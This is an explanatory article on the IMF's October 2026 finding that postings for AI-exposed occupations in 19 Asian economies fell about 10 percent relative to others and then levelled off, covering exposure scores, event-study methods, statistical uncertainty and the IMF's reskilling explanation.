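# The IMF's October 2026 Finding That AI's Effect on Hiring Levelled Off

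## How job postings are used to measure AI's effect on hiring

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that, since ChatGPT's release, job postings in 19 Asian economies for occupations more exposed to AI had fallen by nearly 10 percent relative to postings for less exposed ones. The gap then stopped widening, although AI kept improving.

The finding comes from a chapter of the IMF's regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific, and Lee (2026) summarises it in Korean in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*. The IMF measured AI's improvement by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

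### What a job posting records

A job posting is an online advertisement for a vacancy. It shows that an employer wanted to hire somebody for a certain kind of work at a certain time. It does not show whether anybody got the job, or anything about the people who already do that work. Economists like postings because they are plentiful and appear as soon as an employer starts looking.

The data usually come from firms that collect postings automatically. One of these firms, Lightcast, supplied the postings for *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an earlier IMF study of six countries outside Asia. Lightcast scrapes more than 220,000 websites, including job boards and companies' own career pages. The same vacancy often appears on several sites, so Lightcast's software compares each posting with those from the previous 60 days by title, employer, location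 and other details, and removes duplicates. It then infers the occupation and industry from what the employer wrote.

Lee points out that online job postings miss informal work, small workplaces and jobs that people find through someone they know. A small effect in a poor country is therefore hard to interpret, because AI may not have spread there or the postings may not cover the places where it has. 林 (2026), in *IMF談亞洲徵才*, describes an Asian Development Bank working paper with a similar warning that some 6 million postings from six Asia-Pacific economies over-represent formal, urban and more digital employers.

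Jaumotte and colleagues give some idea of how large the distortion can be. They recalculated the share of postings that ask for new skills, weighting each occupation by its actual employment. The share changed by about 2 percentage points in advanced economies, about 3 in Brazil and roughly 10 in South Africa. Part of the distortion comes from differences in how jobs are filled rather than from websites. An occupation with high turnover posts more vacancies per worker than one where people stay for decades, and firms that fill senior posts from within hardly advertise them.

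The number of postings can also differ from the number of hires, because some postings stay up unfilled and others recruit a dozen people at once, as a call centre's might.

These faults matter less for comparisons over time, provided they stay constant. Suppose software firms post 90 percent of their vacancies online and restaurants post 20 percent. If vacancies in either industry fall by 10 percent, its postings also fall by 10 percent, so the low coverage of restaurants doesn't distort the comparison. A change in coverage in only one group does distort it. If restaurants start posting 22 percent of their vacancies instead of 20 percent, their postings rise by 10 percent even if their vacancies haven't increased, and software postings appear to fall by 9 percent relative to restaurant postings. This is a real possibility where online recruitment is still spreading.

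### How an occupation gets its AI exposure score

AI exposure is a score for how far AI can perform the abilities or tasks an occupation requires, whether or not employers use AI. The IMF's Asian study takes its scores from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), which builds on an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021.

That index starts from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes several hundred occupations by means of 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Against these it sets ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation and text creation. A crowd of raters scored how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for instance, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten scores is that ability's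 exposure to AI, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its abilities:

AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ)

Here AIOEᵢ is the exposure of occupation i, Aⱼ is the exposure of ability j, Lⱼᵢ is the ability's prevalence in the occupation, and Iⱼᵢ is its importance there. If an occupation needed only two abilities, one with an exposure of 6 and a combined weight of 20, and the other with an exposure of 2 and a combined weight of 5, it would score (6 × 20 + 2 × 5) ÷ 25, or 5.2. Work that relies on language and reasoning therefore ranks high, while work that relies on strength or balance ranks low.

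Pizzinelli and colleagues stress that the resulting measure can rank occupations but cannot be used to estimate how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. It is also based on American job descriptions, so using it in other countries means assuming that an occupation's essential abilities are much the same everywhere. They defend this assumption by arguing that differences in equipment rarely change what an occupation basically consists of. That seems safe enough for bookkeepers, but it is harder to defend across economies as different as the richest and poorest of the 19.

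### Exposure is not replacement, and it is not use

Lawyers and telemarketers have similar scores for exposure to AI. Pizzinelli and colleagues use these two jobs to show that the score doesn't measure whether AI is likely to replace workers or assist them. AI can take over much of a telemarketer's work, such as describing products and recording customers' details, while a lawyer is more likely to keep the job and use AI in it.

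To separate them, they built a second score, for complementarity, meaning the likelihood that AI supports a worker instead of substituting for one. It averages six components, which cover communication, responsibility, physical conditions, the gravity of errors and decisions, how unstructured the work is, and the training it requires. The scores run from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons. With θᵢ for an occupation's complementarity, adjusted exposure is

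C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − 0.31))

An occupation at the median, where θ is 0.58, keeps 73 percent of its original exposure score. After the adjustment, clerical jobs rank highest, while managers and professionals drop well down. Pizzinelli and colleagues say that the choice of components is a judgement. They expect it to become outdated, since responsibility will protect jobs less if people come to trust AI with more serious decisions.

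Lee describes the score in the Asian study as a measure of how far AI can imitate the abilities an occupation needs. That description fits the plain score better than the adjusted one. If the IMF used the plain score, its more exposed group includes both lawyers and telemarketers, and the hiring gap is an average over occupations that AI might affect in opposite ways. The mix of these occupations would also differ a good deal between countries. Hennig and Khan (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies*, rated about 40 percent of jobs in Singapore as highly complementary to AI, compared with 3 percent in Laos.

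Exposure to AI is also different from actual use. *Follow the money* (2024) describes the Felten index as a measure of potential exposure because the abilities it covers are too general to match particular work tasks. Other researchers score tasks directly. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a task counts as exposed if access to a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. The index then adjusts its scores based on observed AI use. The paper still distinguishes exposure from adoption and from what happens to jobs.

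An exposure index based on observed AI use can give a very different picture of the workforce. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a measure from the AI company Anthropic. A task scores higher if AI could in theory do most of it, if it appears in a sample of real AI use, and if people use AI to automate it rather than just to help with it. On this measure, 40 percent of American workers have no exposure, and fewer than 10 percent work in occupations that score 0.4 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Two studies of "exposed" occupations may therefore cover rather different sets of jobs. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the Felten index agrees broadly with several alternatives, but their reconstruction of Briggs and Kodnani's index ranked occupations in something closer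 to the reverse order.

### The event study

Once every occupation has a score, the usual method is an event study, which estimates the gap between two groups period by period before and after an event. The event here is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers count the postings for each occupation in each month and take logarithms, so that a fall from 1,000 to 900 weighs the same as a fall from 100 to 90. Then they fit an equation of this kind:

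log Pₒₜ = αₒ + γₜ + Σₖ βₖ (Eₒ × Mₖₜ) + controls + error

Pₒₜ is the number of postings for occupation o in month t. Eₒ is the occupation's exposure to AI, which in the simplest version equals 1 for the more exposed group and 0 for the less exposed group. Mₖₜ equals 1 when t is month k and 0 otherwise, so each month has its own coefficient βₖ.

The other terms control for differences unrelated to exposure. αₒ accounts for an occupation's normal level of postings, because there are always more for shop assistants than for judges. γₜ accounts for anything that moves all occupations together in a given month, such as a recession. βₖ measures the remaining hiring gap in month k. Researchers omit one month, usually the last before the event, which sets its gap to zero and makes it the base for the others. A βₖ of −0.105 means that postings for the more exposed group are 10 percent lower, relative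 to the less exposed group, than they were in the base month.

According to Lee, the Asian study makes its comparisons within the same country, industry and month, and controls separately for how much an occupation allows remote work. Many occupations exposed to AI are desk jobs, so without this control, a retreat from remote work could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Researchers choose where to draw the line between the groups. Liberty Street Economics draws it at a score of 0.2. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares the top quarter of occupations on the Felten index with the bottom quarter and drops the middle. AMRO, a research body for East and Southeast Asian economies, uses the median of a score for vulnerability to substitution, according to *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), its announcement of a study of 84 countries. If AI reduces hiring in proportion to exposure, comparing the extremes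 will give a bigger gap than comparing two halves, even in the same labour market, so a 10 percent gap in one study may be consistent with a 5 percent gap in another.

### Why the groups must move together beforehand

Nobody can observe how many postings exposed occupations would have had without ChatGPT. The event study estimates this from the less exposed group, assuming that postings in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. The two groups don't need to have the same number of postings.

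If postings for exposed occupations had been falling 3 percent a year relative to the rest since 2019, for some reason unrelated to AI, that trend alone would have produced a gap of nearly 9 percent in the three years between the release and late 2025. Anyone who looked only at the later months would mistake that gap for the effect of AI. The earlier months would reveal the trend, because the estimates for 2019 to 2022 would slope downwards instead of staying near zero. The New York Fed economists therefore check their chart for estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero in every quarter before the release, and for a lasting divergence at some point after it.

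Lee reports that the two groups in the Asian data moved almost together until November 2022. That is reassuring, but it does not settle the cause of any later gap, because it cannot rule out a shock after 2022 that hit exposed occupations harder. The equation removes shocks that hit both groups equally, but it would not remove this one.

The method can also understate AI's effect. If AI cut postings by 5 percent in both groups, γₜ would absorb the whole fall and the estimated gap would be zero. If employers instead moved vacancies from one group to the other, the gap would count each move twice. For example, if each group started with 1,000 postings and employers shifted 50 from one to the other, the groups would have 950 and 1,050 postings, a gap of 9.5 percent, even though the total had not changed.

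### A 10 percent gap without a 10 percent fall

The "nearly 10 percent" figure compares postings in exposed occupations with postings in less exposed ones, so exposed occupations may have lost a much smaller share of their own postings. For example, suppose exposed postings go from 1,000 to 990 while less exposed postings go from 1,000 to 1,100. The exposed group is then at 99 percent of its starting level and the other at 110 percent. Dividing 0.99 by 1.10 gives 0.90, a hiring gap of 10 percent. Most of that gap comes from growth in less exposed postings, since exposed postings fell by only 1 percent.

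Very different labour markets produce the same figure:

| What happened | More exposed postings | Less exposed postings | Hiring gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed nearly flat, others grew | 1,000 to 990 (−1%) | 1,000 to 1,100 (+10%) | 10% |
| Exposed fell, others flat | 1,000 to 900 (−10%) | 1,000 to 1,000 (0%) | 10% |
| Both grew | 1,000 to 1,170 (+17%) | 1,000 to 1,300 (+30%) | 10% |
| Both fell | 1,000 to 720 (−28%) | 1,000 to 800 (−20%) | 10% |

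The gap levels off when postings for exposed and less exposed occupations change at the same rate. If both grow by 5 percent the next year, a 10 percent gap stays at 10 percent, and the same is true if both fall by 20 percent. For the gap to close, postings for exposed occupations would have to grow faster than the rest.

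## What the IMF study measured and found

The IMF released its estimate on 15 October 2026 in the second chapter of its *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia and the Pacific, at its annual meetings with the World Bank in Bangkok. Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, had presented the main results there three days earlier. Lee and webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026) both give the chapter's figure as nearly 10 percent. 林 reports that Kirti put it at about 10 percent in the talk.

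### Two totals for the postings

According to Lee, the IMF used about 40 million online postings from 19 economies, ranging from low-income to advanced, with monthly data up to April 2026. webindia123 gives the same number of postings and economies. But a Thai report of Kirti's talk, bangkokbiznews' *IMF ชี้ AI ทำให้ความต้องการจ้างงานลด 10%* (2026), gives 700 million postings.

None of the three explains the difference, but they use the totals for different results. Lee and webindia123 cite 40 million postings for the hiring gap, while bangkokbiznews cites 700 million for the IMF's classification of the AI skills that employers ask for. The IMF may have searched a very large collection for mentions of AI skills and measured the hiring gap on only part of it. An event study needs postings with a known country, industry, occupation and date, from sources that already covered the months before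 ChatGPT's release, whereas a search for skills needs less information. This is a guess, and an error in the talk or the reporting would explain the difference just as well. For the hiring gap, 40 million is the safer number because it comes from accounts of the published chapter.

Divided evenly, 40 million postings come to about 2.1 million per economy. If the series began in January 2021, each economy would have roughly 33,000 postings a month. With 10 industries and 100 occupations, each combination would average 33 postings a month. A count that small typically differs from its average by about 17 percent through chance alone. Averaging over thousands of combinations removes most of this noise, but some remains in each month's estimate.

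The even division is also unrealistic, since employers in large countries post far more vacancies than those in small ones. Unless the IMF weighted the economies equally, a few big online job markets probably dominate the result.

The pooled figure can also hide large differences between countries. Lee notes that the effect still looks small in Asia's low-income economies. If the gap were 14 percent in 12 economies and 2 percent in the other seven, the simple average would be 9.6 percent, although no economy had a gap close to that. According to Lee, the chapter has no separate figure for South Korea, so Koreans can't learn much about their own labour market from the regional number.

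### Comparing occupations within one industry

The IMF compared occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones in the same country, industry and month. For example, such a comparison would use one country's manufacturers in March 2025 and measure how much the ratio of their postings for accountants to their postings for drivers had changed since 2022. In the event-study equation, γ takes a separate value for each combination of country, industry and month, instead of one value for each month.

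This removes much of what could be mistaken for an effect of AI. If foreign orders fall sharply and manufacturers cut hiring by a fifth in every occupation, postings for accountants and drivers fall together and their ratio stays the same. The design also partly corrects for changes in the share of vacancies advertised online. When restaurants advertise more of their vacancies online, postings for bookkeepers and cooks both rise.

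The problem remains if online advertising spreads faster for some jobs than for others in the same industry. That could easily happen, because employers may have moved office vacancies online years before kitchen vacancies. Online postings for cooks would then grow faster than those for bookkeepers, and the hiring gap would widen even if no employer wanted fewer bookkeepers.

Comparing within industries also has a drawback, because it misses any effect of AI that shrinks a whole industry. Suppose translation agencies advertise for 100 translators and 20 receptionists. Their customers begin to use AI instead, orders fall by 30 percent, and the agencies cut all hiring by the same proportion, to 70 translators and 14 receptionists. AI has eliminated 30 vacancies for translators, but the ratio of translators to receptionists is still five to one, so the agencies add nothing to the measured gap.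 The IMF's figure therefore reflects changes in the mix of workers that an industry hires, but not the growth or decline of the industry itself.

Controlling for remote work makes the estimate depend more on comparisons between occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI. A hotel receptionist and a hotel cleaner, for instance, both have to work on site, but AI can do more of the receptionist's work. Many occupations exposed to AI are also suited to remote work, so there are fewer useful comparisons of this kind, and the estimate is less precise.

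Lee reports that the IMF assumes in its projections that AI doesn't affect less exposed occupations at all, and calls this conservative. If that assumption is wrong, the gap understates the total loss of vacancies.

### How the gap opened

According to Kirti, as reported by bangkokbiznews, hiring changed little in the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and employers began to cut back on the occupations that AI could help with most only in 2024 and 2025. Demand for these occupations fell by about 10 percent relative to the others, and then the gap stopped widening. If the gap had grown evenly over those two years, it would have widened by about 0.4 percentage points a month.

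More than a year passed between the release used in the event study and the first clear change in hiring. This delay fits the view that early chatbots weren't useful enough to alter employers' plans. It also makes the release date weaker evidence that AI caused the change, because anything else that hurt office work in 2024 and 2025 would have produced a gap at the same time. Lee points out that interest rates were high and growth was slower in those years.

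Kirti compared the path of the gap with AI's improvement. When ChatGPT was new, AI could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as answering a basic mathematics question. Later it could find and fix errors in code, which might take a person about an hour. By the time of the talk, it could do work that fills a person's day, such as building a machine-learning model to find out what drives a company's sales. According to Lee, the chapter uses METR's time horizon for this comparison and finds that the decline in hiring appeared when AI could handle tasks of about an hour and didn't deepen as AI became able to do day-long tasks.

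| Period | Hiring gap | Tasks AI could handle, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | Close to zero | |
| First months after ChatGPT's release | Little change | A few seconds |
| 2024 and 2025 | Widens to nearly 10 percent | About an hour |
| Up to April 2026 | No further widening | Up to a day |

The dates in the last two rows need care. METR put the time horizon of the leading models at about an hour in March 2025 and reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it takes three doublings, or nearly 11 months, to go from one hour to an eight-hour working day. By this estimate, AI reached day-long tasks in about February 2026, and the IMF's postings end in April.

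That leaves two or three months of postings from the period in which AI could do a day's work, and employers need time to put a new model to use. The data cover the growth in the time horizon from one hour to several hours during 2025, but contain very little about how employers respond to AI that can do a full day's task. METR also measures the time horizon mostly on software tasks, so it is a rougher guide to what AI can do in the jobs of the many exposed workers who don't write code.

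Still, the comparison is evidence against the simple forecast that employers would cut hiring in proportion to AI's abilities. If they had, the gap should have grown several times over as the time horizon went from one hour to four or more, and a change that large would be hard to miss.

### How certain the levelling off is

Neither Lee nor webindia123 gives a margin of error for the estimate or the month in which the gap stopped widening. The dates that the IMF did give set limits on the length of the flat stretch. It lasts four months, from January to April 2026, if the gap kept widening until December 2025, and 16 months if the gap had already reached its full size at the end of 2024.

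The longer figure is hard to reconcile with the IMF's own comparison. If the gap appeared when AI could handle hour-long tasks, and METR is right that this was around March 2025, then much of the widening must have happened during 2025, and the flat stretch is probably no longer than a year.

A few months of flat estimates can hide a slow decline. Suppose the true gap was 9.5 percent in December 2025 and kept widening by 0.2 points a month, half the earlier average pace. Over the next four months, it would be 9.7, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.3 percent. If each monthly estimate were off by half a point, a small error for this kind of data, the IMF's estimates could be 10.2, 9.4, 10.6 and 9.8 percent. A straight line fitted to those estimates is exactly flat, at 10 percent. But if the true gap kept widening at the same pace, it would reach 11.9 percent by December 2026.

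How slow a decline could escape notice depends on the number of months and on the size of the errors. If σ is the standard error of each monthly estimate and n is the number of months, the standard error of the trend is

σ ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)

The sum under the root grows roughly with the cube of n, so a few extra months make the trend estimate much more precise. The table below shows the fastest widening that would still lie within a 95 percent confidence interval, assuming a standard error of 1 percentage point for each month and a fitted trend of zero.

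| Flat stretch | Months | Fastest widening still possible, per month | The same pace over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2026 | 4 | 0.88 points | 10.5 points |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | 8 | 0.30 points | 3.6 points |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | 12 | 0.16 points | 2.0 points |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 16 | 0.11 points | 1.3 points |

Four months of flat estimates couldn't rule out that the gap was still widening at its earlier average pace of about 0.4 points a month, or even at twice that pace, but eight months could rule out both. A full year would rule out all but a slow decline, though a decline of two points a year would still matter to people entering these occupations. The noise could equally hide a gap that had begun to close. Every figure in the last two columns is proportional to the standard error.

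The true standard error may be larger than a sample of 40 million postings suggests, because postings don't vary independently. When a bank stops hiring analysts in five countries, hundreds of postings disappear at once, but they amount to one event when measuring a trend. Precision depends mainly on how many occupations, industries and countries move separately. The months before ChatGPT's release offer a rough check, because AI can't have caused any of the movement then. If the estimates for those months vary by a point or two around zero, a change of that size in 2026 means very little.

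Errors also tend to persist from month to month. A firm that stops hiring analysts in January is probably still not hiring them in February, so four months of estimates contain less information than four independent measurements would. The estimates are also harder to interpret because many Asian employers change their hiring around Lunar New Year, which fell in mid-February in 2026. Comparing occupations within the same industry and month removes effects that are equal across occupations, but not a hiring pause that is longer for office staff than for waiters.

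A margin of error for the change in the hiring gap since, say, the middle of 2025 would be more useful for judging whether the effect levelled off than one for the 10 percent figure. The gap could be clearly larger than zero while its change over the last few months remained very uncertain.

webindia123 is suitably careful here and writes that the decline "appears to have stabilised". Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, was firmer when he presented the chapter to reporters. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "this has stabilized". On the dates available, the levelling off is good evidence that hiring for exposed occupations did not collapse by the spring of 2026, and much weaker evidence that the decline had ended.

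### What the 10 percent figure does not mean

The 10 percent fall in postings for exposed occupations is relative to less exposed ones, but some press coverage left out this comparison. The bangkokbiznews headline says AI reduced hiring demand by 10 percent, and China Daily reports that employer demand in exposed jobs is down 10 percent. A reader would naturally take this to mean that the exposed occupations' own postings fell by 10 percent.

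Reading the figure as 10 percent of jobs lost is a bigger mistake. bangkokbiznews explains in the body of its report that employers have not laid off 10 percent of the workers in these occupations. Employers can advertise fewer vacancies and still keep everybody they have.

Two other IMF figures from the same week make confusion more likely. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said the day after the chapter came out that about 10 percent of jobs might be transformed or newly created. The number is the same as the chapter's, but it refers to jobs instead of postings and includes new jobs. *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (Geo News, 2026) reports the IMF's warning of a "slow-moving tsunami" that will affect 40 percent of jobs. That figure is a forecast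 of how many jobs AI will affect, for better or worse, and doesn't measure what employers have done so far.

All 19 economies are in Asia, so the result isn't worldwide, although bangkokbiznews introduces it by saying that AI is beginning to change the structure of employment around the world. Some of these economies differ from rich Western countries in how exposed their workers are to AI. In India and other emerging Asian economies, webindia123 notes, many workers are still in agriculture and other sectors with little exposure. A similar study of Europe or North America could find a larger or smaller gap.

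Most accounts of the talk mention programmers because Kirti used them as the example of an occupation that AI can help a great deal. The opposite example, according to 林, was work that depends on personal relations with business partners or suppliers. At one point bangkokbiznews applies the 10 percent to programming in particular, but the estimate covers all the more exposed occupations together, and the figure for programmers could be quite different. Suppose programmers account for a fifth of exposed postings. If their postings fell by 30 percent relative to less exposed occupations and the other exposed postings fell by 5 percent, the overall gap would be 10 percent. It would also be 10 percent if programmers' postings hadn't fallen at all and the others had fallen by 12.5 percent.

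Hiring for exposed occupations has levelled off but not recovered, so people looking for work in them still face a relative shortage of vacancies. Lee describes the levelling off as a horizontal line drawn 10 percent lower down, and reports that even the IMF thinks the fall in hiring for these occupations has so far outweighed the new opportunities from AI. Because their postings are at 90 percent of their former level relative to other occupations, they would have to grow about 11 percent more than the rest to return to it.

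## The IMF's explanation: employers still want these workers, with AI skills

The IMF concludes that AI is changing knowledge work more than ending it. In its view, employers cut their demand for exposed occupations when AI became able to do some of the tasks, then kept hiring people for the rest. In *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, Liu (2026) quotes Kirti as saying that employers "now want workers that can use AI to do more". Srinivasan agrees, according to Lee.

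The IMF's argument rests partly on the steady hiring gap. If employers were simply replacing people with software, better software should have led to further cuts. The IMF also finds that employers increasingly ask for AI skills in postings for exposed occupations, and that the firms asking for them have increased their hiring faster than other firms, even in those occupations. The faster hiring is the more striking finding, because if AI mainly replaced people, the firms furthest ahead with it should be cutting the most.

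### The skills that employers ask for

Kirti sorted the AI skills in job postings into three groups. The most basic is general literacy, or understanding AI well enough to use it in everyday work. The second is specialised skills, such as prompt engineering (writing instructions that get reliable results from a model) and building agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). The third is connecting AI to a firm's own data and knowledge. In the talk reported by bangkokbiznews, Kirti said that many firms have built up information they have never fully used, so people who can make it available to AI could raise productivity.

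One method for doing this, retrieval-augmented generation, appears by name in the postings. Software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A claims handler at an insurer could ask about an unusual policy and get an answer based on the policy's wording.

It is less clear how much faster demand for these skills grew in exposed occupations. bangkokbiznews reports that demand is twice as high in the most exposed occupations as in others, but that compares levels rather than growth, and some programmers and data analysts needed AI skills long before ChatGPT. If the share of postings asking for AI skills had risen from 4 to 6 percent in exposed occupations and from 2 to 3 percent in the rest, demand would have been twice as high in exposed occupations from the start, and both shares would have grown by half. If both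 shares had started at 1 percent and reached 6 and 3 percent, the gap would have appeared only after ChatGPT.

林 describes a slide from the talk showing that demand for skills changed more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. That fits the second example best, though a rise of 2 points against 1 would fit too. So demand for AI skills probably rose more in exposed occupations, but the evidence doesn't show that it rose twice as fast.

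Earlier IMF research found that one in 10 postings in advanced economies, and one in 20 in emerging ones, require at least one new skill (Georgieva, 2026, *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*). This larger figure includes new skills other than AI, so it can't be read as the share of postings that ask for AI skills.

### When new demand makes up for the tasks AI takes over

Suppose a retailer's analysts write 1,000 sales reports a year and spend 10 hours on each. AI takes over the data cleaning, which used to take two of those hours. If the retailer still wants 1,000 reports, it needs 8,000 hours of analysts' work instead of 10,000, a drop called the replacement effect.

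But each report is now cheaper, so managers may order more of them, perhaps one for every shop instead of one for every region. This is the demand effect. Each extra report still takes eight hours of human work, because somebody has to choose the question, check the figures and explain the result. At 1,250 reports a year, the analysts would again work 10,000 hours.

The demand effect therefore offsets the replacement effect when output grows by 25 percent. More generally, if AI takes over a share s of the hours, output has to grow by s ÷ (1 − s). Whether it does depends on how far the cost falls and how strongly buyers respond. Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in quantity for each 1 percent fall in price. If c is the new cost of a report as a fraction of the old one, and the price falls in line with the cost, then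 human hours H, relative to their starting level, are

H = (1 − s) × c^(−ε)

If wages are the only cost and AI is free, c equals 1 − s, and hours rise whenever the elasticity is above 1. Real employers also pay for AI, and for data, software and offices that AI doesn't make any cheaper. The cost of a report then falls by less than the hours do, and buyers have to respond more strongly. With AI taking over 20 percent of the hours, the break-even points are:

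| Wages as a share of the original cost | Price of AI, relative to the wages it saves | New cost of a report | Elasticity that keeps hours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Free | 80% | 1.0 |
| 100% | A quarter | 85% | 1.4 |
| 50% | Free | 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | A quarter | 92.5% | 2.9 |

Even a strong demand effect can leave the IMF's hiring gap unchanged. Cheaper reports might help the retailer lower its prices and open more shops. It would then hire more analysts, but also more drivers and shop assistants, so a comparison within the industry would show no change. The gap narrows only if employers want more analysis for each unit they sell.

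The simple version of this theory doesn't predict a fall followed by a flat stretch, either. If wages are the only cost and AI is free, a 10 percent fall in demand for analysts after AI takes over 20 percent of the hours implies an elasticity of about 0.53. With the same elasticity, demand would be 21 percent below where it started once AI takes over 40 percent of the hours. For demand to stay 10 percent below its starting point, the demand effect has to get stronger over time, so that every further hour AI takes over leads employers to ask for another hour of human work.

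AI could plausibly eliminate some work before it creates new work. A manager can stop commissioning first drafts as soon as a chatbot writes acceptable ones, so the savings come quickly. New uses take longer to find, and connecting AI to ten years of company records requires people to plan it, build it and check the results. Early losses followed by new work would match both how the gap changed over time and the kinds of skills Kirti described.

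The alternative is that employers gave AI few additional tasks after the first round, although it could have done more. Demand for workers would then hold steady without any new demand effect, and slow adoption would be a reason to expect losses later. Figures from Southeast Asia suggest that this applies to at least some occupations. The UN's labour agency, the ILO (2026), found in a July brief on the region that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing, which is consistent with the IMF's explanation. But it also found that workplace use of generative AI was comparatively limited in many clerical and administrative jobs, despite their high exposure. Where employers hardly use AI, demand can't be holding up because they want workers with AI skills.

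### Do firms hire more because they adopt AI?

About 6 percent of firms in the IMF's data ask for AI skills in their job postings, and the IMF treats these as adopting firms. Lee describes the figure as a lower bound, and a firm can use AI without mentioning it in a posting. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), a study of American postings, also treats mentions of generative AI as a proxy for its use, because use inside firms is hard to observe.

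Firms that adopt AI hire more, but adoption may not be the reason. A software exporter with a full order book, for example, has the money to try AI and would hire more people even without it. A struggling competitor would buy no AI tools and hire nobody.

The method of identifying adopting firms can produce the same result by chance. Suppose two firms each publish 20 postings in the first year, and every posting has a 1 percent chance of mentioning AI, however the firm uses it. In the second year, one firm publishes 40 postings and the other publishes 10. The growing firm has a 45 percent chance of mentioning AI at least once in its 60 postings, while the shrinking firm has a 26 percent chance in its 30. Across many such firms, those counted as adopters would show faster growth even though AI had no effect on hiring.

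Classifying firms by their postings in one period and measuring their growth in the next would remove most of this bias, but not the part that comes from firms adopting AI because they expect to grow. Lee and webindia123 don't report whether the IMF used this method.

The IMF reports that demand for workers in exposed occupations has grown faster at adopting firms than at other firms. That finding fully supports its explanation only if adopting firms also have a smaller hiring gap than other firms, which faster growth alone doesn't establish. Suppose an adopting firm goes from 100 postings for analysts to 120, and from 100 postings for drivers to 140, while other firms don't grow at all. Demand for analysts has grown faster at the adopting firm than elsewhere, but its analyst postings have fallen 14 percent relative to its driver postings, so the firm is adding to the hiring gap.

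Whether so few firms could steady the whole market depends more on their share of exposed postings than on their share of firms. If exposed postings at all other firms fell by 2 percent in a year, and adopting firms published 6 percent of exposed postings, they would have to increase theirs by 31 percent to offset the fall. If they published 30 percent, an increase of less than 5 percent would be enough. The second case may be closer to the truth, because large employers publish more postings and are therefore more likely to mention AI in at least one.

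### New work or new wording

An employer can add "familiarity with AI tools" to an old advertisement without changing the job. This is easiest with general literacy, the first of Kirti's groups. It is harder with the third, because an advertisement for somebody to connect AI to the firm's records describes a task that person will have to do.

In a count of postings, existing work described in new words can be indistinguishable from new work. The following example assumes that postings for less exposed occupations don't change.

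| Postings for exposed occupations | At the start | After the fall | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for AI skills | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Don't ask for AI skills | 980 | 860 | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

In the last year, postings that ask for AI skills rise by 50 and the others fall by 50. On the IMF's reading, 50 old vacancies disappeared and employers created 50 new ones. But employers could instead have published the same 50 vacancies with a line about AI added. In that case, the growth in postings that ask for AI skills doesn't explain why demand held steady.

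Researchers can separate these possibilities by looking at the duties in a posting as well as the skills. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) sets out a way to do this with American data. It extracts the individual tasks from each posting and scores their exposure to AI, to distinguish a shift in hiring from one job to another from a change in the tasks of comparable jobs. The work has probably changed if analysts' postings now list checking AI's output where they used to list compiling tables, but probably not if the duties are the same and only the list of skills is longer.

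Even when the new work is real, it doesn't necessarily go to the same people. 林 notes that the Asian Development Bank's working paper on digital skills separates using existing AI tools and models from developing AI systems. An office worker can learn to use a chatbot in a few weeks, but building agents takes much more technical knowledge. If most of the growth is in development, employers may still be recruiting "programmers" or "analysts" while turning away many of those they would have hired in 2022. According to the World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Better Jobs in East Asia and Pacific* (2026), AI is increasing demand for analytical and social skills as well as AI expertise, so a short course in prompting may not be enough.

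Such postings were also rare until recently. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) compares 29,587 postings that mention generative AI with 6.9 million others that the same 595 listed companies published for the same 214 occupations from January 2022 to December 2024. Those that mention generative AI make up only about 0.4 percent of the total. A keyword search misses some, and the share has surely risen since. But if the share was anywhere near as low in Asia, openings for people with these skills were far too few in 2024 to make up for a fall of several percent, and they would have had to multiply very quickly to stop the decline by early 2026.

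The IMF accepts that new postings asking for AI skills haven't yet made up for the postings lost. In the example above, employers first withdrew 120 postings without AI skills and added only 20 with them. They later withdrew 50 and added 50, which left the earlier net loss of 100 in place. Another reason for caution is that earlier work by IMF staff linked the spread of AI skills to lower employment in some occupations, although it also found that vacancies asking for these skills offer higher pay.

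## The case that displacement is delayed

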